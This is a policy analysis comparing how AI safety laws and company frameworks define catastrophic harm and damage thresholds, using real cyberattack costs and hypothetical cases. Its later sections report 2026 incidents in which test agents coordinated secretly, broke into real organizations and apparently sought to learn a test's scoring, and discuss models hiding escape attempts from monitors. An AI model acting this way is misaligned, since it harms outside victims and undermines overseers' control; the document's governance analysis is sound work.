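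The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the most general version of this argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. A *decisive* risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds through smaller, connected disruptions, for example to security, political institutions and the economy. Each disruption may look manageable by itself, but together they weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

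If Kasirzadeh is right, a regulator that looks only for single disasters could miss the period when prevention is still possible. The final shock might easily exceed a billion-dollar threshold, but the model that caused it might have contributed only a small part of the damage.

Her argument is about how catastrophes could come about, and it doesn't show that the law should cover every small harm. She discusses its implications for governance but doesn't propose a statutory definition or a replacement for the damage threshold. Diffuse damage also differs from accumulative risk. A billion dollars of scattered fraud every year is diffuse, but if victims and banks absorb the loss and the total stays level, it isn't leading to a collapse. A legislator applying her distinction would need evidence that the harms reinforce each other.

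### The case against them

A developer can't work out from an open definition what to do in practice. Chemists can assess whether a model could help someone build a nerve agent, and their answer can guide the tests. But the question of whether a model could have a "significant impact" on society as a whole has no clear limit, because any product with 100 million users probably has such an impact. Critics made the same complaint about SB 1047's catch-all clause, but that clause required "comparable severity" to a list of disasters.

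When the law sets no threshold, the company or the regulator has to decide what counts as hazardous. Under the European code, the company makes the initial decision about which additional risks are systemic and where to set its tiers, though it has an obvious interest in leaving itself room to release its products. The Commission can disagree later, and by the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Developers may therefore do more than they need to out of caution, or do less and hope that the Commission won't object.

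Thresholds provide less certainty than this argument suggests because, as the Future of Life Institute objected in 2024, preliminary tests can hardly show what an attack would cost. The American definitions do provide certainty about which kinds of harm count. For example, a developer can be confident that SB 53 does not list mass unemployment, however large the cost.

By naming four risks, the European code offers much of the same benefit without setting a sum of money. A developer knows it must test for harmful manipulation, even if it doesn't know how much manipulation is too much. Developers face the most uncertainty in the open-ended search for further risks.

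### Mass manipulation

Suppose a political group uses a model to hold private conversations with 3 million voters before a close election, identify what each voter fears, and invent stories to match. If this changes the votes of 1 percent of them, those 30,000 votes could be enough to decide the election.

SB 53 doesn't cover this campaign at any scale, because the campaign kills nobody, destroys no property and isn't on the list of crimes. Lowering the threshold wouldn't change that, because a stolen election has no dollar value. The European code clearly covers the campaign, and its emphasis on long, personalized conversations closely matches the example. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might cover the campaign if a foreign government ran it, since that could count as weaponization. If an American group ran it, the bill would probably cover it only if a court read "civil liberties" separately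 from competition and labor markets.

The objection about certainty still has some force. Campaigns have always tried to persuade people, and the code doesn't explain where persuasion ends and "strategic distortion" begins. One developer might set its highest tier at a model that persuades as well as a professional campaigner, and another at one that persuades five times as well. But regulators can compare such tiers and push companies toward a common standard, whereas a definition limited to deaths and property damage gives them no tiers to compare. For manipulation, the case for a definition without a sum of money is much stronger.

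### Large-scale fraud

If 10,000 unconnected fraudsters used the same model to take €1,000 from each of a million Europeans, they would take €1 billion in total. The loss would be financial, so the argument that money can't measure the harm wouldn't apply.

The European definition can include this loss but isn't certain to, because the code doesn't name fraud. A regulator could call it harmful manipulation, because the model deceives a large population with personalized messages. The developer would answer that each fraudster targets only a hundred people, and that the code's drafters were thinking of democracy and fundamental rights. The regulator could also rely on "economic security", one of the examples a developer must draw on when looking for other risks. But the developer may assess fraud and conclude that it isn't systemic, particularly if older models would have helped the fraudsters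 almost as much.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill fits fraud even less well. Ordinary fraudsters are not adversaries of the US government, and a model that follows their instructions is neither out of control nor scheming against its operator. Fraud also doesn't obviously erode economic competition.

A legislature could cover this loss more reliably by naming fraud and setting a threshold for the total damage a model adds in a year. Developers would still have to estimate how much of the fraud would have happened without the model, but they would know that the law required this estimate.

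## Testing the definitions on real losses and worked cases

The drafters of the American laws never explained why they chose $500 million or $1 billion. One way to judge these figures is to compare them with the losses from large computer failures and thefts. AI caused none of the five events below, but a developer forecasting a catastrophe would have to estimate the same kinds of losses.

### What five real events cost

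Russian military hackers released NotPetya in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program spread on its own to companies around the world and made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The estimate doesn't separate lost business from damaged property, but some victims published their own figures. The drug company Merck reported about $260 million in lost sales for 2017 and about $285 million in extra costs. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million, largely from business lost in the following weeks, though it also had to reinstall about 45,000 computers.

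In February 2024, a ransomware gang shut down Change Healthcare, which processes payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. About $2.2 billion went on responding to the attack, including restoring the payment system, and about $0.9 billion was lost business. The total leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that waited weeks for their money. Most of those payments did eventually arrive, but the delay could still be expensive. If a hospital waits two months for $10 million and borrows that amount at 8 percent a year, it pays about $133,000 in interest.

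In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a cyber insurance firm, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Nobody stole anything, and the computers worked again once someone removed the faulty file, so nearly all of the cost was lost business and staff time. Delta Air Lines, for example, reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, but saved about $50 million on fuel because of cancelled flights, so the outage cost it about $500 million overall.

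The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was almost the opposite, because nearly all of the loss was stolen property. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit borrowed and bought replacement coins and continued to honor customer withdrawals, so it lost comparatively little business.

The cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its assembly lines in September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies cyber incidents in the UK, put the cost to the British economy at about £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion), according to Computer Weekly. Its modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. GB News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn* reports that the vast majority was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers. The Centre also counts the cost of responding to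 an attack and rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

| Event | Estimated loss | Who made the estimate | Lost business or property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide | White House | No overall split. About half lost sales at Merck, mostly lost business at Maersk |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion for its owner | UnitedHealth | $0.9 billion lost business, $2.2 billion response costs |
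| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for 499 large companies | Parametrix | Almost all lost business and recovery work |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Bybit and the FBI | Almost all stolen property |
| JLR, 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in Britain | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Mostly lost output |

All five totals exceed $1 billion, so a single event can reach the threshold. But only the Bybit theft clearly exceeds it in stolen or damaged property alone. NotPetya may have done so too, because it destroyed so much data, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

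### One attack, several totals

The total loss from the JLR attack depends heavily on what one counts. JLR (2025) reported £196 million of cyber-related costs in its own accounts for July to September 2025. That is about $260 million, roughly a tenth of the Centre's estimate and well below even SB 1047's threshold.

These costs don't include the profit JLR lost while its factories stood still. Before tax and exceptional items, JLR went from a profit of £398 million in the same quarter of 2024 to a loss of £485 million. In the following quarter, JLR (2026) reported a loss of £310 million, against a profit of £523 million a year earlier. Over the two quarters, the company's result worsened by:

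(£398 million + £485 million) + (£523 million + £310 million) = £1.716 billion

The attack explains only part of this. JLR also blamed American tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and its planned withdrawal of older Jaguar models. Some of the sales were only delayed. Production was back to normal by mid-November, and JLR (2026) reported in May that revenue for January to March was 51.4 percent higher than in the previous quarter. The fall in revenue, which was several billion pounds, is also much larger than JLR's real loss, because a carmaker that builds fewer cars buys fewer parts. A lawyer who wanted a large total could still use the revenue figure.

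The Centre's estimate also includes losses at other firms. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that more than half of the cost fell on JLR and the rest on suppliers and businesses further down the chain. Computer Weekly puts the number of other organizations at more than 5,000, so they lost less than £950 million between them, or under £190,000 each on average. Diffuse damage usually comes from many separate events, but a single attack caused these losses, so SB 53's single-incident rule would not exclude them. Its requirement that the damage be to property might exclude them, since the hackers never touched most of these firms' systems.

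### Whether lost business counts as damage

SB 1047 required $500 million "of damage" but didn't define "damage". In ordinary speech, an attack that costs a company $2 billion in sales has done $2 billion of damage. The bill's final text also supports this broad reading. Its clause on crimes by a model requires $500 million of "damage" and separately requires conduct that results in death, serious injury, "property damage, or property loss". If "damage" meant only damage to property, the drafters would hardly have needed both. A broad reading also suits the clause on critical infrastructure, because an attack on a power grid hurts people mainly by cutting off their electricity, rather than through the cost of the ruined equipment.

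SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property", and defines property as "tangible or intangible". A developer would argue that next month's sales are not property, because nobody owns them yet. California's Supreme Court has drawn a similar line in other areas of law. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), it refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a large gas leak, which it treated as purely economic loss, distinct from property damage. In *Another Planet Entertainment v. Vigilant Insurance* (2024), it held that the presence of the coronavirus in a building generally did not amount to "direct physical loss or damage to property" under an insurance policy, so a closed concert venue usually could not claim under that wording.

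The state has two good counterarguments. First, the insurance policy required *physical* loss, but SB 53 covers intangible property, which should include data. If ransomware locks a factory's production data, the factory has lost property, at least temporarily, and that data could be valued by the income it would have produced. Second, SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares. The legislature would have had little reason to exclude it unless "loss of property" might otherwise include some purely financial losses, and it did not exclude lost income.

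The developer's reading still seems somewhat stronger for firms whose own systems were not attacked. A parts supplier that loses orders because JLR's factory is closed keeps all its machines, money and data. The question is more open for the company that was attacked, particularly if the attackers locked or deleted its data.

The RAISE Act of 2025 had wording between the two. The New York State Senate's text required $1 billion "of damages to rights in money or property". The plural "damages" usually means compensation, which can include lost profits, and a right to money could include payments due under a contract, but a shop has no right to sales it might have made to future customers.

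No court appears to have decided these questions. SB 1047 never became law, New York replaced the RAISE Act's wording before it took effect, and SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. Until a court rules, a developer can't be sure whether the damage from an attack like the one on JLR would count as $2.5 billion, a few hundred million or something in between.

### How a computer crime law adds up losses

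Long before there were AI laws, lawyers had to decide when small losses could be added together. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes some offenses more serious and allows some private lawsuits when losses total at least $5,000. That total can include losses to "1 or more persons during any 1-year period". When the federal government brings a case, it can also count losses from a "related course of conduct" affecting other computers.

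The law therefore doesn't require a single incident. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a company accused of breaking into a rival's website argued that each break-in had to cause $5,000 of harm on its own. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, ruling that losses from several intrusions could be added together. The words "any 1-year period" also prevent a criminal from evading the threshold by stealing half in December and half in January, which would produce two smaller totals if the law used calendar years.

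The act's definition of "loss" also settles the dispute about lost business. It includes the cost of responding to an attack, the cost of restoring data, and revenue lost because of an interruption of service, which leaves much less room for argument about a case like JLR than California's law does.

### How insurers add up losses

Insurers have argued about similar wording in disputes over much larger sums. Insurance companies often buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, which might pay only for losses above $100 million from any one "event". Suppose a storm damages 50,000 houses at $10,000 each, for a total of $500 million. If the storm counts as one event, the reinsurer owes $400 million. If the damage to each house counts as a separate event, the reinsurer owes nothing.

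Some contracts group losses by event and others by their originating cause. In *Axa Reinsurance v. Field* (1996), Britain's highest court explained that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause can be a lasting state of affairs. If an underwriter misunderstands a type of risk and writes 300 bad policies over three years, his misunderstanding can be the single cause of all the losses, but it isn't an event. Courts decide whether losses came from one event by looking at how close they were in time and place, whether they had the same cause, and what the people responsible intended.

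The insurance dispute after the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows how much the wording can matter. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of cover per "occurrence". Some insurers were bound by a form that treated all losses from one cause, or one series of similar causes, as a single occurrence, so they had to pay for only one. Other insurers' policies left the word undefined, and a jury decided that under those policies the two plane strikes were two occurrences.

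The closest insurance case to diffuse damage involved Lloyds TSB, a British banking group whose salespeople gave bad pension advice to about 22,000 customers in the 1980s and 1990s. The bank owed more than £125 million in compensation, but no customer's claim exceeded £35,000, and its insurance covered only the part of each claim above £1 million. The policy allowed the bank to combine claims that resulted from a single act or omission, or a "related series" of them. The bank argued that all the claims came from its failure to train and supervise its salespeople. In 2003 Britain's highest court ruled that the bank could not combine the claims, because each customer's claim was based on the bad advice that customer had received.

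A developer could similarly argue that although a model's poor safeguards may explain a million thefts, each victim lost money because of a separate deception. English insurance cases don't bind a Californian court, and the judges were interpreting a contract rather than a safety law. Still, the case shows that a word like "series" may not be enough to combine small losses that share only an indirect cause.

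### One phishing campaign under each rule

Suppose one gang uses a model to send phishing messages for ten weeks, and a million people each lose $1,200, for a total of $1.2 billion. The largest loss that counts depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the rule groups together | Largest loss that counts |
|---|---|---|
| By event, read narrowly | Each deception separately | $1,200 |
| By event, read broadly | All the deceptions on one day | About $17 million |
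| By cause | Everything that results from the gang's plan | $1.2 billion |
| By year, as in the hacking law | All the gang's thefts within 12 months | $1.2 billion |

The event rule gives a total far below $1 billion even on the broad reading. SB 53's "single incident" is closest to this rule. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" in the July 2025 version was closer to the cause rule and would have let the state add up the losses from the whole campaign.

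The last row uses the hacking law's method of adding up losses, but not its definition of loss. The Supreme Court observed in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the law's terms "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files, so money that a victim sends to a fraudster may not qualify. But this restriction would make little difference to prosecutors of a large campaign, because if each victim spends $40 worth of time securing their accounts, 125 victims are enough to reach $5,000.

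Suppose instead that 10,000 unconnected fraudsters use the model, and each takes $1,200 from each of 100 people. The victims' total loss is the same. Under the hacking law's method, each fraudster has a separate total of $120,000, because a prosecution covers a person's own offenses and related conduct. Under the cause rule, the state could argue that the model's release caused the entire loss. A court might well find that connection too remote, since each fraudster chose to steal.

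A criminal law deals with what one offender did, and an insurance contract deals with what one policyholder lost, so neither was written for this situation. An AI law deals with one model, which may be the only thing that thousands of crimes have in common. A legislature that wants to include those crimes would have to specify that losses are added together if the same model contributed to them within a year.

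### Company thresholds

Companies that build frontier models also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, uses a far higher threshold than any of the laws. The April 2025 version defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, gave an example of a catastrophe with figures of the same size.

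If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 200 times SB 53's and 400 times SB 1047's. The damage from NotPetya would be a twentieth of OpenAI's threshold. Even the Consumer Federation of America's estimate for all American cybercrime in 2025, $148.2 billion, would be below it.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Money | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
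| SB 1047, final | "Mass casualties" | $500 million of damage | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | No |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No |

OpenAI's definition is broader than SB 53's in other ways. "Economic damage" naturally includes lost business, and the definition has no single-incident rule, so very large losses spread across many incidents could count. A model that added $250 billion a year in losses from small frauds would meet OpenAI's definition but probably not SB 53's.

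OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. This is reasonable for a document that sets priorities for a company's staff. A law with the same threshold would be much weaker, because no safety plan would have to cover a model that could enable a $50 billion attack, five times the cost of NotPetya.

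In practice, OpenAI judges whether a model is dangerous by what it can do with suitable tools and access, not by estimating damage in dollars. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing every step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had called the evidence for this preliminary. The dollar figure helps determine which kinds of capability the company tracks, and the tests then measure those capabilities, so nobody has to forecast the cost of an attack from early tests.

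On August 18, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so its definition of severe harm may change. OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra in September.

#### A second framework for the law

OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that the European code calls for. It uses California's figures, covering risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A model that might enable the $50 billion attack could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall short of severe harm under the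 *Preparedness Framework*.

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths. The difference probably matters little, because OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", which leaves room for other severe harms.

OpenAI has to satisfy both California and the European Union, and its compliance framework covers more kinds of cyber risk than SB 53 does. SB 53's cyber category is limited to unsupervised attacks, while OpenAI's also includes models that make attacks easier for malicious people. The second of its three tiers includes models that help small organizations carry out more attacks by removing bottlenecks. This comes closer to covering diffuse damage than anything in SB 53. If a model let a gang of five attack 4,000 small firms, costing each firm $300,000, it could reach the second tier even though no single attack came near $1 billion.

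OpenAI also has a counterfactual clause. To reach its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, a model must give a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to 2021 tools would provide. Like SB 1047's baseline, the 2021 baseline stays fixed as technology improves, but it is stricter because it is about three years older.

The framework is much less developed for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets out no tiers of capability, and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which are easier to recognize by their scale than by any one message. But it means OpenAI has no stated limit for the kind of harm most likely to be diffuse.

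### Five cases under four texts

In each of the following cases, a frontier model makes a large contribution to the harm and does something a smaller model could not have done. None of the cases involves publicly available information. The disputed points are the kind of harm, its size and how to add it up.

- **Grid attack.** A criminal group uses a model to plan an attack on California's power grid and directs every step. The attack burns out equipment worth $2 billion.
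- **Small thefts.** An AI agent with no human supervision deceives a million people over ten weeks and takes $1,200 from each, for a total of $1.2 billion.
- **Exchange theft.** An unsupervised agent takes $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in an hour.
- **Medical errors.** A chatbot gives wrong advice that harms 10,000 patients, at a cost of $100,000 each. The total is $1 billion.
- **Shutdown.** An unsupervised agent locks California's main container ports out of their own scheduling systems for two weeks and then restores access. It destroys nothing, but businesses lose $2 billion in income.

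| Case | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047, final | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack, $2 billion | **Yes.** Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | **Yes** if the model gave precise instructions. **Uncertain** if it only found the flaw | **No.** People directed the attack | **No.** People directed it, and it involved no listed weapon |
| Small thefts, $1.2 billion | **Probably yes.** Autonomous crime, and no rule against adding thefts | **Probably yes.** Same reason, and the text names property loss | **Probably no.** Many separate incidents | **Probably yes.** Autonomous crime and no single-incident rule |
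| Exchange theft, $1.5 billion | **Yes.** Autonomous crime | **Yes.** Autonomous crime with property loss | **Yes.** Unsupervised theft in a single incident | **Yes.** Autonomous crime |
| Medical errors, $1 billion | **Probably no.** No crime, and the catch-all is a poor fit | **Probably no.** Uncertain if the advice was grossly negligent | **No.** No listed conduct, and separate incidents | **Probably no.** Uncertain if the advice was grossly negligent |
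| Shutdown, $2 billion | **Probably yes.** "Damage" seems to include lost business | **Probably yes.** Same reason | **Uncertain, probably no.** Lost income may not be lost property | **Uncertain.** Lost income may not affect "rights in money" |

#### The grid attack

SB 53 would cover the same attack if the criminals gave the model a target and left it alone. A self-spreading program would be a harder case. The attackers who released NotPetya, for example, had little control over where it went. But if a model writes such a program and people release it, the program acts without supervision and the model does not, so SB 53 probably wouldn't apply.

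If the model only found the flaw, the state could still rely on the catch-all clause in SB 1047's final text, since $2 billion of damage to a power grid is surely as severe as the listed harms. The developer would answer that the legislature chose to require "precise instructions" for cyberattacks, and that a court shouldn't use a general clause to remove that condition.

#### The small thefts

Time matters most here. If the agent had instead used one flaw at one large bank to empty the million accounts in a night, the thefts would have happened in one place, by one method and within a few hours. Courts look for these features when they apply an event clause, so SB 53 would probably cover the thefts. In the original case, the thefts took place through separate conversations over ten weeks and have little in common except the agent.

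The total is also only $200 million above SB 53's threshold. If the police recover the money of 200,000 victims, the remaining loss is $960 million, which is below the threshold, but the law doesn't specify whether to subtract recovered money. If the victims' banks refund them instead, the total stays the same because the banks bear the loss. Neither point would matter under SB 1047's lower threshold.

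#### The exchange theft

This is the only case that all four texts clearly cover. It closely resembles the Bybit theft, except that people carried out the real theft. If North Korean hackers had used a frontier model but directed it themselves, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have covered the loss. SB 1047 probably wouldn't have either, except through the catch-all, since a cryptocurrency exchange is hard to describe as critical infrastructure.

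Cryptocurrency prices can also move a theft across the threshold. If an agent steals 400,000 coins worth $2,600 each, the loss is $1.04 billion. If the price falls to $2,400 the next day, the same coins are worth $960 million. Courts normally value stolen property at the time of the theft, which would put this loss above the threshold.

#### The medical errors

The total of exactly $1 billion satisfies the RAISE Act's "at least one billion dollars" but not SB 53, which requires "more than" that amount. SB 53 would not cover the case even if the total were higher, because medical mistakes are not among the conduct it lists.

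The RAISE Act comes closest to covering the errors, because serious injuries to 100 of the patients would meet its casualty threshold even if they happened separately. But the advice would have to be bad enough to count as a crime, and the chatbot would have to act without meaningful human intervention. The definition would not apply if the chatbot advised doctors who then made their own decisions, and even if it advised patients directly, the developer could argue that the patients intervened by choosing to follow the advice.

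#### The shutdown

Container ports count as critical infrastructure, so SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure would apply if lost income counts as damage. The state would need to rely on that clause, because it is less certain that the case would meet the bill's final clause, on crimes by a model, which separately required death, serious injury, property damage or property loss.

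Under SB 53, the agent's conduct qualifies as an unsupervised cyberattack, and two weeks of continuous disruption from one intrusion is very probably a single incident. The only obstacle to coverage is the word "property". The state's best argument is that the ports lost the use of their own data. That might make the ports' losses count, but importers, truckers and shops whose data was never locked would bear most of the $2 billion.

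The answer would be different for an accident. Suppose an AI agent wrote a security update, sent it out without human review and caused an outage like CrowdStrike's. SB 53 would not cover the outage, even if a court counted all the lost business, because the agent would not have committed a cyberattack or theft, or evaded anyone's control. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that an outage that cost $5.4 billion and hit hospitals and airlines was a grave harm of comparable severity.

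## The agent incidents of 2026 and the dispute over a federal threshold

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. None of these incidents came close to causing a billion dollars of damage. Congress was then considering bills that would write California's definition, or something like it, into federal law. Some of the bills would also use the definition to decide when the government may stop a model, something California never used it for.

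### What the agents did

In the best-known incident, from July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked.

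On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts reviewed the companies' recent disclosures and found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. To cross SB 53's threshold, Mythos 5's package would have had to cause an average of about $67 million in damage to each of the 15 systems.

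SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, so models that have caused only a small loss may still pose such a risk. Suppose a group of agents breaks into a software company and does $2 million of damage, but the same agents could have broken into a payment network and destroyed $3 billion of property. Their developer would have to consider the payment network attack in its safety framework, and the break-in at the software company would be good evidence that such an attack is possible.

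The small loss matters much more for incident reports. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt in these cases. The only other ground for a report is the rule on models that deceive their developers. The secret message board might count as deception, but OpenAI would also have to conclude that it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents that attack another firm and still reasonably argue that California's law didn't require a report.

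### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill uses California's damage threshold, single-incident rule and exclusions, but changes the list of conduct.

The most important change is that the weapons clause now includes a "cyber weapon". SB 53 doesn't cover the earlier example of a $2 billion grid attack, because criminals directed every step. The FRONTIER Act probably would cover it if the model helped to write the malware, since its weapons clause applies however closely people direct the model. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and a stolen password or a persuasive email is hard to describe as one.

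The same clause replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This excludes a model that only translates documents for the attackers, but it may also exclude far more dangerous help. If a rival's chatbot gives anyone the same instructions for a pathogen, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available. SB 1047's original wording prevented this argument by comparing the harm with what would have happened if no covered model existed. Read literally, the clause might also let a developer point to its own released model. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), refers to help "not otherwise publicly available". Adding "otherwise" to the clause would stop a developer from pointing to its own model, but not to a rival's. A separate exclusion in the bill disregards what other foundation models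 provide, so a court could borrow that rule for the weapons clause.

#### What developers would have to report

The bill's list of critical safety incidents is much wider than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. They would also have to report deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and interprets the loss-of-control rule as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

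On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's incidents are less clear, because the bill doesn't define loss of control. If engineers tell a model to attack a practice target and accidentally connect it to a real company, the model may do exactly what they asked. The developer could then argue that it lost control of the test but not of the model.

Mandatory reporting could also lead developers to inadvertently train models to hide their escape attempts. The same essay notes that officials would see fewer reports whether a model had learned not to try or had learned to try only when nobody is watching.

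#### When the government could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, once the developer has had a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the order could come first. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

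A developer could demand a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order but could not otherwise review it until a final order replaced it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Suppose a developer has a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and plans to publish its weights on Friday. An attack might not come for two years, but the Secretary would have to act by Friday to prevent the release, and a literal reading of the definition would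 allow it. A developer would answer that "imminent" must add a further requirement, because Congress would hardly have used the word if every catastrophic risk qualified.

Independent evaluators would apply a different test. The largest developers would have to hire licensed organizations to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The model in the earlier New York example would probably pass, because its benefits of $5 billion a year are 100 times the expected damage from the attack it might enable.

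That comparison does not apply to emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend the model despite an evaluator's approval if new evidence suggests that someone is preparing the attack.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their own bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after a "covered incident".

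One kind of covered incident occurs when a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damages. The dollar threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. "Economic damages" should include lost business, so the government wouldn't have to prove that a closed factory had lost property. The other kinds of incident, which require no damage, are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control. Loss of control includes any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

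The bill has no list of crimes and no single-incident rule, so it could cover diffuse damage. A chatbot whose wrong advice kills 10 patients in 10 towns could qualify, as could an AI agent's faulty security update that costs airlines and hospitals $5 billion. Neither would count under SB 53. The hardest requirement to meet might be that the system's conduct *cause* the damage, because a developer could argue that patients or doctors made the final decision.

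Fraud can also qualify, at least if a court reads "a developer or operator" to mean that either one's lack of intent is enough. In the earlier example, an unsupervised agent takes $1.2 billion from a million people over ten weeks, or $120 million a week, so the losses could cross the threshold in the first week. Shutting the agent down then would save later victims about $1.08 billion.

The government could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". It could not stop a model on the basis of tests showing that the model would probably help someone release a pathogen next month. The triggers without a damage threshold partly make up for this, since deception or loss of control may come before any serious harm, but they don't apply when a model helps a terrorist by following instructions.

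#### The exception for tests

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible in principle, because evaluators often provoke bad behavior on purpose and a company shouldn't face a shutdown order for testing for it. But the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic models' breaches of real organizations all happened during tests.

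Officials could argue that the exception ends when an agent leaves the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's real computers were not part of one. A developer would reply that "other structured testing" is a separate category with no such definition. The officials' reading makes more sense, because the exception would otherwise protect the kind of escape that a shutdown power is meant to stop. The drafters may not have considered the problem, since their text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

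The bill may not cover models that a company has not released. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model would fall outside the bill if "such technology" means the particular model, but would be covered if the phrase means the company's large AI systems in general.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. The bill is based on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June aimed mainly at the federal government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing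 more than $1 billion in damages.

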